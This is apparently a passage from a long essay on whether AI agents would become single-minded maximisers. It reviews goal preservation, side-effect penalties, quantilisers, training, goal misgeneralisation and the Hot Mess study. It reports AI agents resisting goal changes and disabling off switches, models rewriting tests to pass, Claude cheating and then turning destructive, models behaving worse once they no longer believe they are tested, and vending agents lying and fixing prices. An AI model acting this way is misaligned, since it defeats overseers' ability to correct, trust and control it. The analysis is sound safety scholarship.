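Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the argument for goal preservation, even for an agent with only one goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025, they distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). Bostrom's argument appeals only to means-rationality. They claim that abandoning a goal never violates means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

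A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press it. According to Southan and his colleagues, she is never irrational about her means, because she works towards the goal while she has it and stops only when she no longer wants a blue wall.

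The critic replied that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because at that moment she wanted the wall to be blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she kept wanting it. The paper's answer to such objections is that people normally shouldn't throw away means they will need later, but that the case is different when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails. The critic thought this missed the point, because neglecting a necessary means makes an agent irrational whether or not it still has the goal when it fails.

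Both sides seem to be right about some goals. Someone who plans to see a film tonight loses nothing if she stops wanting to see it. But Gandhi, who wished not to murder anyone, would presumably have refused to become a man who was happy to murder, even though that man would have had no regrets. The critic's objection is strongest against an agent whose goal is like Gandhi's.

The difference can be put as two ways of adding up the future, which another participant in the discussion wrote as formulas:

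fixed standard: Σ V₀(sₜ)

changing standard: Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world on day t. V₀ scores it by the goal the agent has today, and Vₜ by the goal it has on day t. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day for 100 days. If it keeps its goal, it will make 1,000. If it switches to making ten cakes a day after the first day, it will make ten paperclips and 990 cakes. Under V₀, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores ten. Under Vₜ, both score 1,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it could make 20 cakes a day, switching would score 1,990 and it would switch. It would do better still to adopt some very easy goal immediately, as the same participant pointed out.

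Southan said that his argument doesn't depend on any particular formula and doesn't predict what an AI will do. He accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claimed only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent from giving up its goal. When the same participant suggested that real AIs might care about their goals in Gandhi's way, Southan found this plausible. But he pointed out that it concerned the AIs people are likely to build, while Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would hold for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

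If the paper is right, an AI that wanted paperclips could rationally let its owners retrain it. It could also refuse, so its owners couldn't count on its cooperation.

The paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, because Bostrom describes it as an agent that resists any attempt to change it. An agent that always does whatever leads to the most paperclips is using the fixed standard. The timing problem matters more to people who want to build a different kind of agent. Southan said he hadn't thought about how to create an AI that holds its goals as lightly as a plan to see a film. The participant who wrote the formulas believed that others had tried to describe an AI indifferent to changes in its goals, but had not yet done so satisfactorily.

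## Would a smaller goal, or a penalty for side effects, remove the danger?

If a paperclip maximiser would resist changes to its goal, its builders need to choose a safe goal before they switch it on. The easiest option is to ask for fewer paperclips. A stationery company doesn't need as many as possible, and a million would take only about a tonne of steel.

### A million paperclips and no more

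In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that a smaller goal would remove the danger. A reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so it expects to gain more by counting its paperclips again than by stopping. He thinks the agent would carry on unless its motivation were of a special kind or its goal penalised plans with very wide effects. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary, makes the same point about an agent whose goal is only ten paperclips.

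Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the warehouse holds a million paperclips. If it recounts and makes up any shortfall, it can be 99.99 per cent sure, which adds 0.0009 to its expected score. Another recount might take it to 99.999 per cent and add 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and stopping adds nothing, so the agent never stops.

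Counting the paperclips does no harm in itself, but a powerful agent could also build better scales, a second computer to check the first, and a fortress to keep out thieves. An agent told to make at least a million paperclips can make spares in case some are faulty. If it must make exactly a million, spares would make it miss the target, so it would put more resources into counting and guarding them.

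A small penalty for effort changes the result. If the penalty is 0.0001 per recount, the agent still makes a net gain of 0.0008 from the first, but the second would add less than the penalty, so the agent stops. An agent that is already 99.9 per cent sure can't gain more than 0.001 from any plan, so it will reject every plan with a penalty larger than that. An agent with an unlimited goal might gain 10²⁷ paperclips, so it would accept almost any fixed penalty.

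But this penalty is for effort, and some very harmful acts take little effort. Dumping acid into a river takes less work than treating the acid, so the penalty makes dumping more attractive. The agent could also accept a single penalty of 0.0002 for writing a program that checks and guards the paperclips forever, and still gain nearly the whole 0.001. And builders who ask for a limited number of paperclips may not get an agent with a limited goal, since language models have sometimes pursued objectives without limit when told to keep them in balance.

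Builders could instead let the agent stop as soon as it is 99 per cent sure it has met its goal. This removes the reason to recount, but the agent could still choose any plan that reaches 99 per cent, including one that poisons the river.

### Whatever the objective leaves out

The builders could extend the goal to protect the river, the air and the workers' fingers. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduces a set of small test environments, describes how long such a list could get even for a robot that carries a box across a room. The robot mustn't break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into anyone, and nobody would think to write down every requirement of this kind.

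*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically why a long list may not be enough. In its model, the state of the world, s, consists of L quantities that a person cares about, and her utility, U(s), rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible and forces trade-offs between the quantities. Each quantity k also has a minimum, bₖ. The robot maximises a proxy for her utility that rises with only J of the quantities (J < L).

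They prove that if this process settles down, every quantity missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still give up a little of a missing quantity for slightly more of something in the proxy, so the process wouldn't have settled down.

Suppose a town can use 100 units of river water for making paperclips or for drinking. If P units go to paperclips and W to drinking, the town's utility is √P + √W. The robot's proxy for this utility is P alone.

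| Water for paperclips | Water for drinking | Town's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The robot improves things at first, so an owner who checked early would be pleased. By the time it has taken 80 units, the town is no better off than before the robot started. If the owner adds drinking water to the proxy, the robot will keep some, but the same theorem then applies to the air.

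In this example, the worst possible result is a utility of 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that utility can fall below any given level under two conditions. States of the world that are far enough out in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one quantity missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. (Formally, the set of possible states with U(s) ≥ u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u.) They illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same eventually happens with any other pair of the four.

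The model assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. That is roughly true of a machine that can use any atom on Earth, but much less true of one that runs a factory. The theorems also apply only if the proxy always rises with the quantities in it, so they don't cover an agent that wants a million paperclips and no more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the robot could keep every unmentioned quantity constant, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain. Alternatively, the person could keep changing the proxy. In the example, she would ask for paperclips until the water was split equally, and then switch the robot off. For this to work reliably, the robot must not waste resources or change the world faster than she can react. It must also let her change its goal, which the paperclip maximiser wouldn't do.

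### Penalising change in general

Nobody can list every quantity that a robot should keep constant, so researchers have tried to penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. The aim is an agent that walks around a vase rather than breaking it to save a second or two, but still breaks eggs when somebody wants an omelette.

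Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can never return to the four states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven of the eight states, and the penalty is 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the others. Under relative reachability, each further broken vase raises the penalty, though the third adds only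 0.125.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares, and found that the choice of baseline mattered a great deal. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with the reachability penalty took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected their reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Agents avoided both mistakes when the penalty compared the future effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that step.

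Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at the i-th other goal after an action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the other goals are breeding trout and making batteries, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Tipping acid into the river would cut its possible trout score to 4, but free some tanks and raise its possible battery score to 12. The changes add up to 6 + 2 = 8, and the total score for doing nothing is 20. If λ is 0.5, tipping the acid lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 × 8/20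 = 0.2.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In principle, penalising gains also discourages an agent from gathering money and influence, so the formula directly targets instrumental convergence.

In five gridworlds, an ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. An agent with the new penalty and a perfect model of its surroundings got the best result in all five, although its other goals were random. A version that learned by trial and error, without such a model, still disabled the switch.

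These worlds had only dozens of states, while *SafeLife*, a game by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. Their paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), called avoiding side effects a large and unsolved problem.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the attainable utility preservation penalty in the game, using a single randomly generated extra goal. On one task, the agent earned 11 per cent more reward than an agent trained without the penalty and caused 61 per cent fewer side effects. On another, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects. When they raised the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

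### Why a penalty can miss the harm

The size of the test worlds isn't the only difficulty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI driving along a motorway does nothing, it will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that a penalty comparing each action with a crash wouldn't discourage the AI from spilling coffee in the car.

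A penalty on change may also apply equally to good and bad changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI is penalised according to the weight of waste it releases. If one process releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another releases two tonnes of poison, the AI would choose the second process. Builders could set a higher penalty for poison, but then they would again have to list the harms to avoid.

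The size of the penalty is also hard to set. In the factory with three plans, a weight of just over 0.7 on each unit of harm was enough, but there the harm was already known and measured. A cautious builder might start with a high penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. Suppose the agent does nothing when λ is above 0.34 and does serious harm when λ is below 0.31. If she lowers λ from 0.35 to 0.30 in one step, the agent will go from doing nothing to doing serious harm.

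Greater competence makes one of these problems worse. Lindner and colleagues note that many environments are chaotic, so a tiny action can lead to a very different future. An agent that can predict this in detail may find that even starting a lorry changes next month's weather. Every useful action would carry a large penalty, and the agent might do nothing. Its builders could lower the penalty to get it to act, but the penalty might then be too small to prevent real damage. So with a crude penalty, a better understanding of the world may not make an agent safer, contrary to the competence objection.

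Attainable utility preservation could also miss harm to other people, because it measures what the agent could achieve rather than what happens to them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss distant effects that don't change the agent's scores on its other goals. If none of those goals depends on the village downstream, the agent could poison the village without incurring a penalty.

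### Choosing at random from the better plans

Another approach keeps the goal but makes the agent less determined to find the best plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

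A quantiliser starts with ordinary actions, such as the plans human managers usually come up with. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common plans, yielding 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to a million paperclips, and the plan with the highest yield is a catastrophe.

| How the agent chooses | Average paperclips | Chance of catastrophe |
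|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 500,500 | 0.1% |
| At random from the best 10% | 950,500 | 1% |
| At random from the best 1% | 995,500 | 10% |
| The best plan | 1,000,000 | 100% |

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level. In the example, choosing from the best 10 per cent of plans gets the owner about 95 per cent of the paperclips with a hundredth of the maximiser's risk.

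This guarantee depends heavily on how safe the ordinary plans are. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that one version of it assumes people setting a goal may forget to mention some possible failures but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That assumption looks doubtful for pollution. If 40 per cent of managers dump acid because it is cheap, the most productive tenth of their plans may all involve dumping. A quantiliser offers some protection against a bizarre plan that no human manager would try, but hardly any against ruthless practices that are common in business.

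The risk also builds up. An agent that takes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every day has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one within 100 days. An agent limited to the sort of actions people already take may also never find a cure that no human researcher would have thought of, which is the kind of result that makes people want a superintelligence.

### Language-model agents

Little work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to apply relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or quantilisers to language-model agents. One practical difficulty is the number of possible states. Krakovna and colleagues said their exact measure was unworkable beyond gridworlds, and an agent with access to a company's email, bank account and computer files has far more states to consider.

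Recent theoretical work has focused more on the underlying problem of an incomplete objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a fixed objective which scores only outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent would need great competence to do serious damage, because if it acted at random it probably wouldn't get a code change accepted, and the grid would stay much as it was.

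This reverses the competence objection, but it applies to an agent that finds the best possible way to maximise its objective, which a trained language model may not do. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. In the river example, the agent would be just capable enough to take 50 units of water.

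Adding terms to an objective can create new problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for something useful only as a means can make an agent do very badly at its real goal. Suppose a batch of paperclips is worth 100 points to an agent but takes 1,000 days to make, which is 0.1 points a day. Its builders also give it 0.2 points for each day it has money in the bank, but it would have to spend that money to make the batch. The agent scores more by keeping the money, so it makes no paperclips.

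Some experimental evidence supports the rise and fall in the river example. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and are then used to score a language model during its training. As the researchers optimised harder for the predicted score, it kept rising, but performance by a truer standard, itself a model standing in for human judgement, peaked and then fell. This second measure let them see where the peak was, whereas a factory owner who could measure only paperclips would just see the count keep rising.

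## Does the way AI systems are trained produce single-minded agents?

Developers don't write a goal into a language model as a formula, as somebody did for the agents in the factory and river examples. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the output improves by some measure. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI, describes such systems as "grown". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that train them, makes the same comparison in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Whether this process could produce a paperclip maximiser depends on what each stage of it strengthens.

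### Learning from text, reviewers and tasks

In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. It reads part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only a piece of a word). Training tries to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −ln P(the word that actually came next)

Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory poisoned a river and the villagers were "furious". A model that gave "furious" a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9 on that word, compared with 0.9 for a model that gave it 0.4. Learning how people feel about poisoned rivers helps a model predict many sentences, so after trillions of words it has learned a good deal about this.

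At this stage the knowledge doesn't motivate the model. The same training teaches it to predict the polluter's internal memo as accurately as the villagers' petition, and it will continue either document. If it has anything like a goal, it has a different one for each writer it imitates. It would be surprising if this stage alone produced a maximiser, because hardly any of those writers wanted only one thing.

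The second stage teaches the model how to behave. Developers show it examples of good answers. Then reviewers, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer a score, r. A common formula is

P(a reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a refusal to falsify water samples scores 3 and an answer that helps scores 1, the formula predicts that reviewers will prefer the refusal 88 per cent of the time. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, often with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary human writing, much as a quantiliser stays close to ordinary plans.

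Anthropic also trains its model, Claude, on what it calls a constitution. According to Amodei, this document mostly explains general principles and the reasons for them, rather than listing things to do and avoid, and it encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and thoughtful person.

At this stage, the model's understanding begins to affect its behaviour. It could have written the refusal before, and now it usually does. But one model might refuse because of what the poison does to the village, and another because reviewers like refusals. The two would behave differently only where reviewers can't see the harm, so reviewers can't score the difference.

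In the third stage, the model practises tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests. It makes several attempts, and training strengthens whatever it did in the better ones. Suppose it tries eight times to repair a factory's stock-control program. Two attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average. If one successful attempt repaired the program and the other secretly altered the tests, training strengthens both behaviours equally. Altering the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

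This stage comes closest to producing a maximiser, because the score usually depends only on the result. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, because a system that has to finish a long job in an unpredictable world must foresee obstacles and keep going when a plan fails. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and changes its plans at once when a move blocks them. MIRI thinks the same persistence would lead a powerful system to treat people who got in its way as obstacles.

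Stockfish does stop when the game is over, though. A model that has practised thousands of separate repairs, each with its own ending, may have learned to finish whatever job people give it without preferring any particular job next. Such a model would be very different from a paperclip maximiser, but it could still do harm during a job, and could do more if the job lasted for months and covered a whole business.

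### Keys, trees and tomatoes

An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its training score measures exactly the right thing. For example, a system rewarded for profit might learn to pursue paperclips instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests is a simple case. Opening a chest required a key, so an agent that sought keys did well in training. Thorstad also describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. Chopping as fast as possible worked there, but it led to deforestation in other environments.

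In reward hacking, the score is flawed. Designers gave one agent a better score when it could see fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. This agent did what its designers had rewarded, while the key collector pursued something that had only accompanied the reward.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about the keys. It replied that hoarding them would be a poor strategy because the game gave points for opening chests. That is correct, but the answer depends on knowing the rules. The key-collecting agent had no description of the game and learned only from its own successes, which were consistent with both collecting keys and opening chests as the goal.

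Agents like these understand nothing about people, so their mistakes don't show whether a system that understands its designers would make the same ones. Thorstad expects a language model to make fewer mistakes, but understanding prevents a mistake only if it affects what the model does. A model learning to repair a stock-control system could know that the factory's owner wants honest records, but if it passed the tests by altering them, training would still reinforce that behaviour.

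### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023) gave the most careful argument that language models have made the old warnings out of date, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He thought that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares should now expect it to be easier to get an AI to do what people intend. His evidence was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said.

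Earlier warnings featured machines that fulfilled a request without doing what the person meant. In an essay by Yudkowsky, somebody wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish can come true even if she is hurt or killed. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

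Barnett separated two problems. The first is to produce a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the function favours. He argued that MIRI had once treated both as hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first. Understanding human values wouldn't have been enough, because a machine that understood them might lie about them or keep quiet, but GPT-4 would state its judgement to anyone who asked. Barnett said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he acknowledged that the writers at MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

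This helps the builders who could never finish their list of things to protect. An owner could ask a language model to judge each of the factory's plans, and it would flag the poisoned river even if nobody had thought to mention rivers. But if an agent searched hard for plans that the judge would approve, the judge might become unreliable, as the reward models did in the study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

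Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He thought the difficulty was in getting an AI to prefer something rather than just predict it, and that the complexity of human wishes makes this harder because there is more to get right. He would also rather give a superintelligence traits such as corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it, than put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of it. He thought these traits were missing from the training text because people don't have them. Another participant answered that people write about such traits, so a model can learn what they are.

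One of Barnett's critics pointed out that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. A defender replied that the stranger would be slower than the machine and know little about its plans, whereas a language model's grasp of human values can be part of the same system that makes the plans. This does seem to make the knowledge much easier to use, but someone could still build a system that used it only for planning, as the paperclip maximiser does.

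Some participants doubted that anyone could tell whether a real model cares about people's wishes or only predicts them, even if a model such as GPT-4 reliably acts on those wishes. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but he asked how robustly they care. Their concern might compete with other things they care about, turn into a desire for approval in new situations, or fail when a much more powerful system acts on it for a long time. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters.

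According to Thorstad, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. Yudkowsky disputes that the second claim follows from the first. GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours doesn't settle the dispute, because it shows only how an old model answered a question.

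### Many odd goals

MIRI's recent writing has partly moved away from the story of an AI given a badly chosen order. *The Problem* says that developers are extremely far from knowing how to give a superintelligence any particular goal. MIRI expects training to produce goals that are unpredictable proxies for whatever the developers rewarded. It also warns that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without sharing their values. The LessWrong edition, *The problem* (2025), says that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us.

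Yudkowsky and Soares question whether having many goals would lead an AI to care about people in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI which acts nicely 95 per cent of the time needn't be 95 per cent nice, since it may have quite different reasons for acting that way. They also imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which might make people repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't think this outcome is plausible, but use it to show how much damage one missing value could do.

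A simple calculation shows when a small amount of concern would help. Suppose an AI can spend the Earth's resources on paperclips or on towns where people live well. It gives paperclips a weight of 0.9 and towns a weight of 0.1, and x is the share of resources it spends on paperclips.

- If its score is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), it does best with x = 1, and the towns get nothing.
- If its score is 0.9√x + 0.1√(1 − x), each extra paperclip matters less than the one before, and the towns get 1/82 of the resources, or about 1.2 per cent.

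An agent with two goals can therefore behave exactly as if it had only one. But under the second formula, an agent that cared even a little about people would still leave them much of the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would enjoy their share. An AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant any wish, including one to destroy humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences might lead it to alter the people it preserved, much as conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, and they don't expect an AI to reach even this point.

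This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that several goals are automatically safer than one. But it applies to an AI that can already reshape the world as it likes. An agent constrained by courts, rivals and people who can switch it off may never be able to act on its oddest preferences. The argument also doesn't show that an agent with several goals would be as eager to seize power as an agent with one. Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks come from his other goals, and a model that had learned similar scruples from human writing might refuse to take over a steel industry even if it also had a strange preference for wire.

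Such scruples wouldn't have to be entirely human to be useful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AIs with alien motives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use. The same might be true of these AIs. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on a strange mind smarter than us to turn down a chance of power.

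### Amodei's characters

Amodei rejects the idea of a single-minded machine more directly. He describes a pessimistic argument that AI systems trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and go on to seek power in the world. He thinks this argument tacitly assumes that models focus on "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by calculating consequences. Anthropic's research, he says, has found models to be far more psychologically complex.

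In his account, a model picks up a vast range of humanlike motives, or personas, from the text it learns to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas rather than creating a new goal from nothing. It can also teach a model how to do its work. For example, a purchasing agent might learn to bargain honestly as part of the job, without calculating each time whether honesty would bring in more wire.

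Amodei also reports an experiment in which Claude cheated on training tasks, although its instructions forbade it, and then became destructive in other ways. He explains this by saying that Claude had decided it must be a bad person. The destructive behaviour stopped when researchers changed the instructions to invite the cheating. If his interpretation is correct, the training strengthened a bad character more than a desire for high scores.

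In the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, and one participant defended him. Both sides have a point. *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish as its model of a goal-directed system and describes an AI that "is optimizing a goal" and resists being given a different one, which is close to the picture Amodei criticises. But Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, and they still expect a disaster. Amodei's criticism therefore weakens the argument from Stockfish more than it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

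He still thinks AI could be dangerous, because he expects some of the strange behaviour that training produces to be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect rebellion of itself. Another might decide that humanity deserves extinction for the way it treats animals, or that the world is a video game in which the aim is to defeat every other player. A model could also have a power-hungry personality, and enjoy being an evil mastermind more than achieving any particular goal.

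None of these systems would be a paperclip maximiser, and several would harm people on purpose rather than as a side effect. Amodei thinks that theory alone doesn't show such failures to be inevitable or even probable, but that the risk is real and hard to remove. He also gives a reason to be careful with test results, including those of his own company, Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it no longer believed this, it behaved worse. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in believing that it can train good character, but this finding runs against that interest.

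### A hot mess?

If training produces a jumble of motives, an AI's failures might point in no particular direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail consistently, as an agent with the wrong goal would, or inconsistently, like somebody who is simply in a muddle. Several of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They split a model's error into two parts:

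error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1. The table applies these measures to three machines that should each fill 100 boxes of paperclips a day.

| Boxes filled on alternate days | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
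|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first machine makes the same mistake every day, as if its target were 110 boxes. The second is also wrong every day, but its average is correct.

Hägele and colleagues gave models science and general-knowledge questions, real programming problems, and questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually taking at least 30 samples for each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

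The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

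Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The results are evidence against the paperclip maximiser as a forecast, but weaker evidence than they appear to be, because error-incoherence is a proportion and can rise while a model becomes steadier. If bias² falls from 80 to 5 and variance from 20 to 15, the model's outputs scatter less, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.75.

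Most of the tasks also tested ability rather than motive, and a student who gives five different wrong answers to a chemistry question may still know what career she wants. The open-ended safety questions had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time to a question about its own disconnection. A fixed plan to survive therefore looks unlikely in that model. But variation in words or methods doesn't rule out a fixed aim, since an agent could bribe an inspector one day and falsify samples the next, both to make more paperclips.

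Developers can also reduce the scatter. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent that has poisoned a river can't restore it and try again, but it can often check a plan several times before acting. Amodei also says that models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, because longer tasks require it. His claim is compatible with the study, since a model can finish longer jobs than its predecessor and still fail erratically at the edge of its ability. However, the models in the study all date from 2025, and newer ones can work for much longer.

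Hägele and colleagues point out the most important limit themselves. They divide bias into two gaps, one between what a model does and what its training rewards, and one between what its training rewards and what people want. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, because a correct exam answer is just what the examiner wants. Hägele and colleagues worry that this gap would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because greater capability shrinks both the first gap and the variance. A factory agent scored only on paperclips would then become more dependable as it improved, and would poison the river whenever doing so raised its score.

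## What have AI agents done when told to maximise a profit or a score?

Researchers have tested language models by giving them small businesses to run and scores to raise. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, has conducted the longest series of these tests, putting models in charge of vending machines. Early models lost track of their deliveries. Later ones have lied to suppliers, fixed prices and refused refunds, and one kept arranging prices with its rivals after noting that this could be illegal.

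### Calling the FBI about two dollars

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded the company, described their first test in *Vending-Bench* (2025). A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and refills the machine. Backlund and Petersson wanted to find out whether a model could keep doing these simple jobs sensibly over a long period.

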